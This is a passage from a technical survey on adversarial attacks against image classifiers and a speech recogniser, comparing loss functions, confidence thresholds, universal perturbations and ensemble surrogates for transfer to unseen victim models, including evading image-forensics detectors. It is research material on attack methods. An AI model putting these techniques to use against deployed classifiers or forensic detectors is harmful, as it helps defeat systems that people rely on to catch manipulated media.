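The attack transfers far better at T = 5, where it keeps widening the margin, than at T = 0.5. This supports a high threshold over a low one such as κ = 5. Weng and colleagues reject any fixed threshold and want the margin to grow throughout the attack. But a hinge with κ = 200 would also let the margin grow for a very long time, and their results give no reason to think it would fail.

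The rates from ResNet-50 also fall slightly when T rises above 10. An early stop cannot explain this, since a higher temperature only delays the fading. The size of the target's logit doesn't explain it either. Judging by the plot scales in the published version by Weng and colleagues, that logit ended no higher than about 130 with T = 5 and near 170 or above with the logit loss, yet T = 5 transferred better.

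The margin calibration described earlier does not require choosing a temperature. It reached 76.5% from ResNet-50 and 14.5% from VGG-16. But it did badly on the hardest targets, reaching 23.0% for the class ranked last, compared with 52.4% for the logit loss.

Their third method, angle calibration, uses the features φ that feed the last layer and the weights Wₜ that turn them into the target's logit:

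−Wₜ · φ / (‖Wₜ‖ ‖φ‖).

The angle calibration loss is minus a cosine, so it can never fall below −1, and making the features larger does not improve it. Even so, 77.2% of the examples made with it on ResNet-50 transferred, more than with the unbounded logit loss. A loss evidently doesn't need to be unbounded to work well on that surrogate. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, only 0.5% transferred, and Weng and colleagues could not explain why.

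### Relative cross-entropy

For untargeted attacks, Zhang and colleagues proposed relative cross-entropy in 2022. It is the true class's cross-entropy minus the average cross-entropy over all K classes. The logarithm of the softmax denominator appears in both parts and cancels, leaving

(1/K) Σⱼ zⱼ − zₛ,

where zₛ is the true class's logit. The attacker raises this difference. Its derivative is 1/K − 1 for the true class and 1/K for each of the others, whatever the logits are.

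Ordinary cross-entropy can keep growing without limit after an untargeted attack succeeds, because once the true class's probability is near zero, the loss is roughly the leading wrong class's logit minus the true class's. Relative cross-entropy differs by removing the weak gradient at the start of the attack and changing the gradient's direction. It raises the logits of all the wrong classes equally, so it tends to drive the true class below many of them rather than just the leading one.

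The targeted version of the loss replaces zₛ with zₜ, and the attacker lowers this loss. Cross-entropy with a very large temperature has almost the same gradient, apart from a constant factor. It is also close to the logit loss if the average of all the logits hardly changes during the attack. Weng and colleagues make a similar assumption, that the class weights in the last layer nearly sum to zero, and find that cross-entropy with T = 50 or 100 transfers about as well as the logit loss.

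### Why a fading gradient matters to a sign step

All these attacks move each pixel according to the sign of a gradient. Multiplying a gradient by 0.05 changes none of the signs, so it is not obvious why a fading gradient would do harm.

Momentum is one possible explanation. Suppose an attack adds up raw gradients with μ = 1, and five early steps of strength 0.95 push a pixel upward, for a total of 4.75. Later gradients of strength 0.05 in the opposite direction would need 95 steps to cancel that total, so the attack would keep following directions from before it succeeded. MI-FGSM avoids this by dividing each gradient by its L1 norm, so five late steps can cancel five early ones. Li and colleagues object that this gives a weak gradient the same influence as a strong one. Their algorithm adds the gradients without dividing them and relies on the Poincaré distance to keep the later ones large.

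Rounding is another possible cause. In Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, the worst-case relative error of the main part of the cross-entropy gradient is

error ≤ e / (c(1 − p) · G),

where e is 2⁻²³ for 32-bit numbers, p is the probability of the leading class after scaling, G is the size of the gradient of the top two classes' logit difference, and c is a factor by which the attacker multiplies all logits. This form applies to a targeted attack that has already succeeded.

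With two classes, a margin of 20, G = 1 and no scaling, 1 − p is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The limit on the error is then 58 times the gradient, so the computed value may be worthless. Choosing the scaling factor c to maximize c(1 − p) brings the scaled margin to about 1.28 and reduces the limit to less than 0.00001 times the gradient. Yu and colleagues recompute the best factor at every step. Weng's margin calibration has the same form but fixes the scaled margin at 1, which is close to the best value for two classes.

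Yu and colleagues measured accuracy on the model they attacked, not on a separate victim model. On one defended CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 79.12% under a cross-entropy attack, 40.12% under their loss and 40.07% under the Carlini–Wagner loss, which contains no exponentials. On most of the other CIFAR-10 networks, their loss lowered accuracy by only one to three points more than cross-entropy did.

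Rounding probably had little to do with the plateau that Weng and colleagues found. At a margin of 10 with 1,000 classes, 1 − p is at least 0.000045, and with G = 1 the error is below 0.3% in 32-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic, where e is 2⁻¹⁰, the same margin could make the gradient useless.

A third explanation is that the gradients of the losses point in different directions. The table shows each loss's gradient for the three-class picture with logits of 3, 6 and 1, rescaled so that the target's entry is −1. The rescaling doesn't change the sign of the gradient at any pixel.

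| Loss | True class | Target class | Other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge below κ | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy, T = 0.5 | 0.98 | −1 | 0.02 |
| Cross-entropy, T = 1 | 0.88 | −1 | 0.12 |
| Cross-entropy, T = 5 | 0.60 | −1 | 0.40 |
| Cross-entropy, very large T | 0.50 | −1 | 0.50 |
| Logit loss | 0 | −1 | 0 |

At a low temperature, cross-entropy mainly widens the gap between the target's logit and the highest other logit, as the hinge loss does. A higher temperature spreads the downward push over all the other classes. With 1,000 classes, each one's share becomes tiny, and the loss mainly raises the target's logit. The highest-scoring other class on the surrogate may not be the highest on the victim, so an attack that focuses less on that class could transfer better. If this is the main reason the logit loss transfers better, raising κ would not make the hinge loss as good.

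### Separating the causes of the gain

Moving from a 20-step cross-entropy attack to a 300-step logit attack changed the number of steps, the fading of the gradient, the final margin and the direction of the push. Zhao's figures for ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 can partly separate these effects. The success rate rose by 45.6 points, from 26.9% to 72.5%. Running cross-entropy for 300 steps adds 15.7 points, and using the logit loss for only 20 steps adds 2.4. The remaining 27.5 points appear only when the attacker does both. Extra steps help much more when the loss still has a useful gradient, and most of the advantage of such a loss appears only with those extra steps.

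The Carlini–Wagner result may help separate the effects of the loss's slope and direction. At a positive margin, a hinge that never reaches κ has nearly the same gradient direction as cross-entropy but keeps its full slope. If Zhao's hinge never reached κ, its improvement over cross-entropy came from the slope, and the logit loss's further improvement came from ignoring the other classes' logits. This is only a guess, because Zhao's κ is unknown.

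None of these studies isolated the effect of the final margin. An experimenter could do so by running the logit loss and saving the image each time its margin passes 5, 10, 20 and so on. The same rule would set the direction of every update, and the saved images would show how transfer changes as the margin grows. The experimenter would still have to hold distortion constant, because a perturbation can keep changing within its L∞ limit.

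A different surrogate provides some evidence about fading. In 2021, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon repeated the comparison in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, using versions of ResNet-50 that they describe as robust, which were adversarially trained against perturbations up to a set L2 norm. The attack again took 300 steps, with an L∞ limit of 16/255. The averages below are over ten victims, including the transformers ViT and CLIP.

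| Surrogate | Cross-entropy | Po+Trip | Logit loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 10.3% | 18.7% | 35.0% |
| Hardened to L2 norm 0.1 | 43.9% | 47.7% | 62.5% |
| Hardened to L2 norm 1 | 53.9% | 44.8% | 52.2% |

On the most hardened surrogate, cross-entropy beat the logit loss on seven of the ten victims. A plausible reason is that a small perturbation changes this network's logits less. If the target probability never gets close to 1 within the perturbation limit, the cross-entropy gradient shrinks little, and a loss designed to prevent that shrinking has little benefit. Springer and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their results do show that changing the surrogate can matter more than changing the loss, since cross-entropy on the slightly hardened network did better than the logit loss on the ordinary one.

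### Does continued optimisation overfit the surrogate?

The strongest reason to stop is that later steps may exploit features specific to the surrogate. Dong and colleagues proposed this explanation for I-FGSM in 2017, and Liu, Guo and Gao (September 2026) report new evidence for it in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*. They ran untargeted PGD on a ResNet-50 surrogate and tracked the loss on both the surrogate and an Inception-v3 victim. The surrogate's loss rose quickly, but the victim's soon levelled off. PGD also changed the surrogate's internal features more than the victims'.

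Liu and colleagues attribute this to drift. They suppose that natural images lie near a low-dimensional surface, that different models have similar decision boundaries close to it, and that PGD's gradients lead away from it. Their method, MABT, transforms the image, for example by resizing it, before computing each gradient. It also learns a starting perturbation that works on several slightly altered copies of the surrogate.

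With PGD as the base attack, the average success rate on 12 victim models rose from 15.24% to 20.21% with resizing alone and to 28.59% with both parts. Liu and colleagues use three rounds to learn the starting point and warn that many more rounds may overfit the surrogate.

The PGD result is a serious objection because untargeted cross-entropy does not flatten after the attack succeeds, yet its later gains on the surrogate brought little on the victim. However, the victim's loss levelled off rather than collapsing, so the extra steps were mostly wasted. The main experiments used only ten steps and ε = 0.03, less than half of Zhao's limit, and counted any wrong label as a success.

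The logit loss did not plateau in Zhao's much longer targeted attacks. Its transfer rate rose between steps 100 and 300 for all 12 pairs of surrogate and victim, although the returns diminished. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the rate rose 34 points between steps 20 and 100, and 9 points over the next 200 steps. The rates for cross-entropy and Po+Trip sometimes fell slightly over those 200 steps, mostly on pairs where almost no attacks transferred.

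Random resizing probably explains much of the contrast. When Zhao and colleagues tested the attack's components separately with cross-entropy, resizing greatly improved targeted transfer, while momentum and gradient smoothing barely helped. The evidence for continuing therefore comes from attacks that already use resizing to guard against overfitting. A plain PGD attack with the logit loss might level off just as early. MABT also uses resizing, which suggests that Liu's remedy and Zhao's have something in common.

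### Targeted transfer rates in 2025 and 2026

In 2023, Weng and colleagues reported a transfer rate of 93.3% from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, both convolutional networks, when they combined margin calibration with an existing method that projects the picture onto 3D objects. Rates on other kinds of model can be far lower. In Springer's tests, the logit loss on an ordinary ResNet-50 made ViT output the target class for 3.9% of the pictures, and CLIP for 0.4%. The slightly hardened surrogate raised these rates to 33.4% and 11.2%.

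Targeted transfer remained difficult in 2026. Liu and colleagues still treat it as the harder setting and base their main results on untargeted attacks. The image-generator attack that almost never transferred in tests by Jiang and colleagues is also from that year.

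## The case for capping the loss when one perturbation must serve many inputs

When an attacker perturbs a single picture, extra steps after success don't affect any other picture. But when one perturbation must fool the model on thousands of pictures and the loss sums their results, a change that pushes an already misclassified picture deeper into a wrong class may do nothing for pictures the model still classifies correctly. Capping each picture's loss removes the reward for pushing that picture further once it is well past the decision boundary.

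### Universal perturbations and clipped cross-entropy

A universal perturbation is a single pattern, computed once in advance, that changes the model's label for most of the pictures an attacker adds it to. It usually has to be stronger than a perturbation made for one particular picture. On ImageNet, universal attacks are commonly allowed to change each pixel value by up to 10 on the 255-step brightness scale, while a limit of 2 is often enough to reduce accuracy considerably when each picture gets its own perturbation.

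Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who introduced universal perturbations in 2017, built each one by going through a set of pictures one at a time. Their algorithm adds the current perturbation to a picture and checks whether the label changes. If it doesn't, the algorithm uses DeepFool to look for the smallest extra change that fools the model, adds that change to the perturbation, and trims the result to the size limit. If the label does change, the algorithm skips the picture, which amounts to a threshold at the decision boundary.

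Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, replaced this slow procedure with ordinary gradient steps on an average loss. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ that maximises

(1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ℓ is the cross-entropy of the true class and the sum runs over N training pictures. This cross-entropy has no upper limit, so in the worst case a perturbation could drive the whole average to infinity by fooling one picture. Shafahi and colleagues therefore clip it at a cap β:

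ℓ̂ = min(ℓ, β).

Suppose β = 9 and two pictures have losses of 14 and 0.4. The model gives the first picture's true class a probability of less than one in a million, and the second's a probability of 0.67. The attacker can choose among three steps.

| | Loss, picture 1 | Loss, picture 2 | Plain average | Capped average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 14 | 0.4 | 7.2 | 4.7 |
| Step A | 16 | 0.4 | 8.2 | 4.7 |
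| Step B | 14 | 1.2 | 7.6 | 5.1 |
| Step C | 10 | 1.2 | 5.6 | 5.1 |

Step A gives the highest plain average, although it only makes a badly misclassified picture slightly worse. The capped average doesn't change with step A but rises with step B, which lowers the true class's probability on the second picture from 0.67 to 0.30. Step C makes the same progress on the second picture but gives up some margin on the first. The plain average falls, but the capped average rises as much as with step B because the first picture's loss is still above 9. The cap therefore lets the attacker give up surplus margin on some pictures to make progress on others.

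The algorithm starts with the perturbation δ at zero and goes through the training pictures in small batches. For each batch, it computes the gradient of the average capped loss with respect to δ, takes a step that raises the loss, and brings δ back within the limit. Shafahi and colleagues mostly used sign steps, as in PGD. On CIFAR-10, plain gradient steps reduced a network's accuracy to 42.6%, while momentum, sign steps and Adam reduced it to 13–14%.

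On ImageNet, Shafahi and colleagues used 5,000 training pictures, ten passes and ε = 10. Their method cut accuracy on unseen pictures from 69.7% to 19.8% for Inception-v1 and from 70.9% to 22.5% for VGG-16. With the same pictures and number of passes, the older algorithm left accuracies of 40.7% and 36.0% and took 20 and 6 times as long, respectively. In an MNIST test, reported in an appendix to their preprint (first posted in 2018), accuracy fell to 5.7% with the new method and 24.9% with the old one. These comparisons test the whole algorithm, so they can't show how much the cap contributed.

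### How much each picture counts

The derivative of a loss with respect to the true class's logit roughly indicates how strongly each picture influences the next step. The table shows the size of this derivative for a two-class model. The logit loss here is the untargeted version, which only lowers the true class's logit.

| Picture | Cross-entropy | Weight, plain | Weight, β = 9 | Weight, hinge with κ = 0 | Weight, logit loss |
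|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep in the wrong class | 14 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Past the boundary | 4 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | 1 |
| Correct, but unsure | 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct and confident | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |

Plain cross-entropy gives the most weight to pictures the model already misclassifies and almost none to those it classifies correctly with confidence. Capping the loss removes confidently misclassified pictures from the sum but doesn't give more weight to the confidently correct ones. A hinge loss on the logits does both. The logit loss has no cap, but it doesn't favour pictures that are already misclassified.

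A cap on cross-entropy corresponds to a range of margins. With 1,000 classes, a loss of 9 means that the best wrong class leads the true class by between 2.1 and 9.0, depending on how the model spreads the remaining probability. A loss of 3 means a lead between −4.0 and 2.9, so a cap of 3 can remove a picture from the sum while the model still classifies it correctly. This cannot happen if the cap β is at least log K, where K is the number of classes (log K is 6.9 for ImageNet), because the true class then has a probability of at most 1/K when the loss reaches the cap, and some other class must match or exceed it.

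Shafahi and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 with caps of 3, 9 and 27 and with no cap, using five random sets of training pictures for each. The attack did better with a cap of β = 9 than with none. But the accuracy scale on their chart ends at 30%, so even the uncapped attack must have cut the network's accuracy from 78% to around 30% or less. The worst case, in which a single picture dominates the average, evidently did not occur. Sign steps and a limit on δ probably help prevent it, since no picture can cause an unusually large step.

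### Attacking some classes and sparing others

The balance between inputs matters more when the perturbation must affect them in opposite ways. In *CD-UAP*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) make universal perturbations intended to cause errors on a few chosen classes and leave the model's output for all other classes unchanged. They sum two losses, one that attacks the chosen classes and one that protects the rest, and draw half of every batch from each group.

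For the attacking part of the loss, they tried cross-entropy, the predicted class's logit without any limit, and the hinge on the logits with κ = 0. They suspected that a perturbation can lower a correct class's logit more easily than raise it, so an attacking loss without a limit would overwhelm the protective one. As they expected, cross-entropy and the unlimited logit loss did more damage than the hinge did to the classes they wanted to spare, so they chose the hinge.

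In a test targeting five of CIFAR-100's 100 classes, the best combination lowered a ResNet-56's accuracy by 48.8 percentage points on the chosen classes and 17.3 on the rest. Without the protective loss, the hinge lowered it by 63.2 and 53.7 points, respectively. The cap alone therefore did little to confine the damage to the chosen classes, but it helped by allowing a second loss to take effect.

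For the protective part, cross-entropy did slightly better than the hinge. The attacker lowers the cross-entropy of the correct class, so its gradient fades as the model becomes confident. In the best combination, each part therefore loses influence on pictures where it has already succeeded, abruptly for the attacking part and gradually for the protective part.

Zhang and colleagues also attacked all classes at once on ImageNet, which is the ordinary universal attack. They measured the fooling ratio, the share of pictures whose predicted label changes. The hinge reached 94.2% on VGG-19 (against 93.5% for cross-entropy), 90.2% on ResNet-152 (against 86.8%) and 85.9% on Inception-v3 (against 83.1%). The hinge also gives full weight to pictures that the model classifies correctly with confidence, so the cap may explain only part of these gains.

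### New pictures and new models

A universal perturbation transfers across inputs if it works on pictures that the attacker did not use to compute it, and across models if it works on a network other than the surrogate. The argument for a cap concerns transfer across inputs. A cap spreads the attacker's effort over more training pictures, so the resulting pattern should depend less on any one of them. It does not follow that another network will respond to the pattern in the same way.

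A perturbation made to serve many inputs usually transfers well to new ones. In the attack on VGG-16 by Shafahi and colleagues, the network's accuracy was 23.1% on perturbed training images and 22.5% on perturbed new images. They did not test how the loss cap β affects transfer between models.

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023) ran the closest test of a cap across models in *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation*, a separate project from the 2026 paper by Liu, Guo and Gao. They ran universal attacks with cross-entropy capped at β = 9 and with the logit loss, which has no cap. Each of five ImageNet networks was the surrogate in turn, and the other four were the victims.

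The paper also used two optimisers. SPGD is the sign-step algorithm by Shafahi and colleagues. SGA, the paper's own method, addresses a weakness of sign steps on small batches. Because only the signs count, a gradient of 0.70 for a pixel in one batch and −0.01 in the next produce steps that cancel out completely. SGA adds up the raw gradients from several small batches and then takes one sign step with the sum.

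The table gives average fooling ratios on 50,000 new pictures. Liu and colleagues include the surrogate in their averages, but here it has its own column, and the last column averages the 20 pairs of surrogate and victim.

| Optimiser and loss | On the surrogate | On the victims |
|---|---|---|
| SPGD, capped cross-entropy | 92.8% | 56.1% |
| SPGD, logit loss | 92.5% | 57.5% |
| SGA, capped cross-entropy | 95.3% | 62.0% |
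| SGA, logit loss | 93.5% | 61.8% |

With SGA, the capped loss led by 1.8 points on the surrogates but only 0.2 on the victims. With SPGD, it was slightly ahead on the surrogates and slightly behind on the victims. Individual pairs differed in both directions by up to about nine points. Capping the loss therefore did not improve transfer between models, and changing the optimiser mattered more than changing the loss.

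An important limitation of this comparison is that the logit loss avoids the worst fault of plain cross-entropy even without a cap. It gives won and lost pictures equal weight, as the table of weights shows. None of these studies included a direct test, which would compare several values of β, including no cap, on the same victims.

A low threshold does not seem to prevent universal perturbations from transferring across models. In *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, Hayes and Danezis (2017) trained a network that turns random numbers into universal perturbations. Their loss is the hinge with κ = 0 plus a penalty on the size of the perturbation. They write the hinge with log probabilities, whose differences equal those between the logits.

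On CIFAR-10, the average error rate was 76% on the surrogates and 59% on the other networks. By contrast, perturbations made for single pictures often fail to transfer at κ = 0. A plausible explanation is that a universal perturbation keeps growing to fool the remaining pictures, which can push the easy ones far past the decision boundary. Their final margin can therefore exceed κ, even though the loss doesn't reward any margin beyond it.

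Transfer between less similar networks can be much worse. Zhang and colleagues tested their class-specific perturbations on aircraft pictures from ImageNet, using only their best combination of losses. A perturbation made on VGG-16 lowered accuracy on the chosen classes by 69 points on VGG-16, 40 on VGG-19 and 2 on ResNet-50. The last two figures may be too low, because the table lists VGG-16's original accuracy in place of the other networks'. If they subtracted from that number, the real drop on ResNet-50 was 8 points. They report a drop of 47 points on VGG-16 for a perturbation made on ResNet-50.

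More recent work has tried to improve transfer by varying the surrogate. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) states its objective as an uncapped average. Before each update of the perturbation, its method, DM-UAP, adjusts the surrogate's weights, and then the training pictures, to make correct classification easier. This makes the surrogate harder to fool, and the permitted adjustments grow as training continues. With 500 training pictures, DM-UAP raised the fooling ratio by an average of 12.1% over the best earlier method. The result doesn't settle whether a cap helps, since a capped version of the same attack might do better still.

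### When one surrogate dominates an ensemble

Attackers often compute an adversarial example on several surrogate models at once, hoping that an example that fools all of them will also fool an unknown victim model. The loss is then a sum over the surrogates, and one model's term can dominate the optimization.

In *Exploring Non-target Knowledge for Improving Ensemble Universal Adversarial Attacks* (AAAI 2023), Weng, Luo and colleagues found that averaging the logits of VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 mostly produced a scaled-down copy of VGG-16's output. They computed the loss for a universal attack from this average, as many ensemble attacks do. After the attack, they gave each network the perturbation alone and compared its logits with the average. The correlation was 1.00 for VGG-16 but only 0.72 and 0.73 for the other two. VGG-16 dominated the average because its logits reached about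 300, while the other models' logits stayed below about 25.

Their targeted attack already capped the loss with a hinge (κ = 10), but they applied it to the averaged logits. A cap can redirect effort between models only if it applies to each model separately. Suppose the target class's margins on the three models are 45, −5 and −5, with the same rival class on each. The average margin is 11.7, so the hinge is flat and the attack stops, although two of the three models still output another class. With a separate hinge for each model, the first would contribute nothing to the gradient, and the attack would continue on the other two, which are each 15 short of the threshold.

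Weng and colleagues also tested a version that averages the losses instead of the logits. They say all the methods they compared used the same loss function, which suggests each model had its own hinge in this version. The table shows how often the models output the target class, averaged over eight target classes.

| Targeted attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | Eight victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
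| Average of logits | 69.7% | 32.9% | 29.8% | 14.3% |
| Average of losses | 69.0% | 52.5% | 47.4% | 20.7% |
| Min-max weights | 61.3% | 57.7% | 55.1% | 21.9% |
| Full remedy | 58.5% | 63.2% | 60.6% | 26.8% |

Averaging the losses barely weakened the attack on VGG-16, greatly improved it on the other two surrogates, and raised the transfer rate by 6.4 points. In the untargeted attack, which used cross-entropy without a cap, averaging lowered the share of changed labels on the victims from 67.8% to 65.1%. We would expect this difference if the separate hinges caused the improvement. But the two attacks also have different goals, and Weng and colleagues did not vary κ, so the evidence is only suggestive.

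Weng and colleagues first tried adding a Kullback–Leibler term that makes each model's output probabilities resemble those of the average. This restrained VGG-16 for the first 100 to 125 iterations and then stopped working. The term splits into a part for the target class and a part for the other classes, and the second part is weighted by the total probability of those other classes. When the target probability reaches 0.999, that weight is 0.001. They therefore excluded the target class, rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and compared only those.

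The second part adjusts the models' weights during the attack. In this min-max scheme, an inner step gives more weight to the models with the highest loss, where the attack is doing worst, and an outer step improves the perturbation for those weights. A penalty keeps the weights from becoming too unequal. This goes further than a cap, which only removes the models that the attack has already beaten.

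With the full remedy, the three surrogates' correlations with the average were nearly equal, and success fell by 11 points on VGG-16 but rose by about 30 on each of the other two. Most of the eight victims belong to the same families as the surrogates, but GoogLeNet does not. The transfer rate on GoogLeNet rose from 1.9% to 8.6%, so balancing the ensemble helped but was far from sufficient.

Capping each model's loss separately doesn't guarantee a balance between models either. Hayes and Danezis summed the losses of three CIFAR-10 networks, with κ = 0 as in their other experiments. The resulting error rates were 84.9% on ResNet-101 and 74.2% on DenseNet, about as high as with perturbations made for each network alone. On VGG-19, the error rate was only 49.9%, compared with 66.6% for a perturbation made for that network. Perturbations made only for ResNet-101 or DenseNet produced slightly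 higher error rates on VGG-19 than the ensemble did, at 51.4% and 54.3%. A hinge loss has the same slope with respect to the logits of every model that isn't yet fooled, but a model whose logits change faster with the pixels still has more influence on the perturbation.

### Outputs with many parts

The items in the sum can also be parts of a single output. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, altered recordings so that DeepSpeech, a speech-recognition network, transcribed them as a phrase the attacker chose. The network divides a recording into 50 frames per second and gives each frame a probability for every letter, the space and a blank symbol. A decoder picks a sequence of symbols, merges repeats and deletes the blanks, so "a a b blank blank b" becomes "abb". Many sequences can produce the same phrase.

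Developers train such networks with the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss, which is the negative logarithm of the total probability of all sequences that produce the right phrase. Carlini and Wagner first used this loss for the attack as well. They succeeded with all ten wrong phrases they tried on each of 100 recordings.

The CTC loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in letters that are already correct. If the attacker wants "ABCD" and the network outputs "ABCX", only the last letter has to change, but raising the probability of the A also lowers the loss. Suppose each letter takes one frame, and the network assigns probabilities of 0.6 to A, B and C and 0.1 to D. For this fixed sequence, the loss is a sum of cross-entropies, and its derivatives with respect to the wanted letters' logits have sizes 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9, so more than half of the total comes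 from letters that are already correct.

Carlini and Wagner therefore gave each frame its own hinge with a threshold of zero:

max(highest other score − score of the wanted symbol, 0).

The paper's formula reverses the two scores, but the explanation beside it makes the intention clear. In the example, the first three frames now contribute nothing, so the attacker can devote the whole perturbation to the last.

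To use these hinges, the attacker has to know which symbol belongs in which frame. Carlini and Wagner took this assignment from a first example made with the CTC loss. They then kept the assignment fixed and reduced the distortion, starting from that example. They also gave each frame a separate weight in the sum, since some characters are harder to produce than others. A single weight large enough for the hardest character would be needlessly large for the rest.

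The average distortion fell from −31 to −38 decibels. These figures compare the loudest point of the perturbation with the loudest point of the recording, so a lower figure means a quieter perturbation, and a drop of 7 decibels makes its peak less than half as large. The reduction came from the hinges, the separate weights and the second round of optimisation together, and Carlini and Wagner did not measure their effects separately.

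The quieter examples were also less robust. They reliably worked only with a greedy decoder, which picks the most likely symbol in every frame. With beam search, which considers several sequences at once, the transcription often came closer to the chosen phrase without matching it exactly, probably because the wanted symbol won by only a small margin in many frames. To survive added noise, Carlini and Wagner's examples had to be high-confidence and optimised over random noise, which increased the distortion by about 10 decibels. They left transfer between speech-recognition networks as an open question.

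Language models also produce their output in many parts, one word or word fragment at a time. Adversarial text transfers inconsistently between them.

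## How attack methods compare at equal confidence, distortion or budget

Raising κ gives an adversarial example a larger margin on the surrogate and, almost always, a larger perturbation. Either could explain why the example transfers better. The larger margin may put it past the victim's decision boundary, or the victim may misclassify it because the image has changed more. In the study of four cloud services, transfer rose with the L2 norm of the perturbation, which supports the second explanation.

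The same attacks can rank differently depending on whether researchers match them by confidence, distortion or budget. At equal confidence, every attack has to reach the same confidence threshold κ on the surrogate, however large a perturbation that takes. At equal distortion, the perturbations have the same PSNR or L2 norm, but the margins differ. At equal budget, the attacks share an L∞ limit and usually a number of steps, but their margins and L2 norms can differ.

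### Four attacks on image forensics

The forensics study by Li and colleagues allows comparisons at equal confidence and at equal distortion, because it gives κ and the average PSNR for every attack. Each of its networks detects one of three manipulations in a photograph: a median filter (which replaces each pixel with the median of the 5 × 5 block around it), shrinking to 80% of the original size, or faint random noise. For each test, Li and colleagues attacked 500 manipulated images to make the network classify them as originals. The networks have only two classes, so any wrong answer is also the target class.

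Li and colleagues trained networks of three architectures on two collections of photographs. This let them test transfer to a network with a different architecture, different training photographs, or both. BSnet has three convolutional layers, the first of which must pick out fine detail; BC+net has nine; and VGGnet is a version of VGG-16.

The table shows transfer from VGGnet to BSnet for the median filter, with the PSNR in brackets.

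| Attack | κ = 0 | κ = 12 | κ = 12.5 | κ = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 8.4% (69.1) | 50.6% (54.6) | 70.1% (51.5) | 91.2% (48.1) |
| PGD | 5.4% (67.5) | 55.0% (52.0) | 79.0% (48.9) | 94.6% (45.4) |
| I-FGSM | 27.2% (58.1) | 71.0% (47.9) | 88.2% (45.3) | 96.4% (42.5) |
| MI-FGSM | 27.2% (58.1) | 71.6% (47.8) | 88.6% (45.3) | 96.6% (42.7) |

At every κ above zero, the Carlini–Wagner attack transfers worst and the two FGSM variants transfer best, but the Carlini–Wagner attack also changes the pictures least. At a PSNR of about 48 decibels, where the root-mean-square change is one brightness level, the order reverses. The Carlini–Wagner attack has a transfer rate of 91.2%, PGD 79.0%, MI-FGSM 71.6% and I-FGSM 71.0%. PGD is at a slight disadvantage here because its PSNR is 0.8 decibels higher, but interpolating between its results gives about 83% at the same PSNR, still below the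 Carlini–Wagner rate.

Li and colleagues also ran DI²-FGSM, the attack with random resizing, without a confidence threshold, and varied its number of steps instead. One step gave a transfer rate of 51.8% at 48.3 decibels, the lowest of the five at that distortion. After that step, the attack had fooled the surrogate on only 86.4% of the images, so some examples failed even on the model used to make them.

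The order reverses because the Carlini–Wagner attack, unlike I-FGSM, minimises distortion and so needs less of it to reach the same margin. At the distortion I-FGSM needs to reach κ = 12, the Carlini–Wagner attack reaches κ = 13.

With two classes, margins of 12 and 13 both correspond to a target probability above 0.99999. Yet between them the Carlini–Wagner attack's transfer rate nearly doubles and its PSNR falls by 6.5 decibels, meaning the perturbation is about 2.1 times as large. On BSnet, κ has to rise from 50 to 100 for the same attack's perturbation to grow by a similar factor. Unlike the margin in the straight-line model, VGGnet's margin evidently rises very slowly once it is near 12, so a small change in κ can come with a large change in the image.

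At κ = 0, I-FGSM needs only one or two steps to change the label, and its first step is coarse enough to lower the PSNR to about 58 decibels. It probably overshoots the boundary, which would explain its higher transfer rate at this threshold. A PSNR of 58 decibels corresponds to a root-mean-square change of a third of a brightness level, so if the change is spread evenly, saving the image with 256 levels would remove it.

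### Other networks and tasks

For the median filter, with BSnet as the surrogate and BC+net as the victim, the attacks transfer at similar rates at equal confidence. At κ = 100, the rates range from 83.6% to 86.2%, a difference that could be due to chance with 500 images. At equal distortion, the Carlini–Wagner attack again transfers best. Its rate is 74.0% at 47.8 decibels, compared with interpolated rates of about 65% for the other three confidence-based attacks and 54% for DI²-FGSM.

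The networks that detect resizing are harder to fool. From VGGnet to BSnet, the Carlini–Wagner attack transfers best both at equal confidence and at equal distortion. At κ = 19, it transfers 64.4% of the time, compared with about 52% for the other attacks, and has a higher PSNR (32.2 decibels against 28.9). At roughly 33 decibels, its interpolated transfer rate is 59%, compared with 25.0% for I-FGSM and 22.0% for PGD. All these perturbations are large compared with those in the median-filter test. A PSNR of 30 decibels corresponds to a root-mean-square change of eight brightness levels.

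In the resizing task, how well attacks transfer from BSnet to BC+net depends on how much distortion the attacker accepts. At 42 decibels, the Carlini–Wagner attack would transfer about 84% of the time, nearly 20 points more than PGD and I-FGSM. By 35 decibels that lead has disappeared, and all four confidence-based attacks transfer between 81% and 85% of the time. At 31 decibels, DI²-FGSM transfers 87.6% of the time, more than the other attacks with results near that distortion level.

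This pair also shows that a higher κ can reduce transfer. As κ rose from 80 to 100, the Carlini–Wagner attack's transfer rate fell from 85.2% to 80.4%, and those of PGD and MI-FGSM fell by one to three points. Li and colleagues suggest that some images moved so far that they crossed the victim's decision boundary twice, so the victim classified them correctly again while the surrogate was still wrong. The decline in the ADMM sweep on MNIST probably had a different cause, since the attack there could no longer reach κ on the surrogate.

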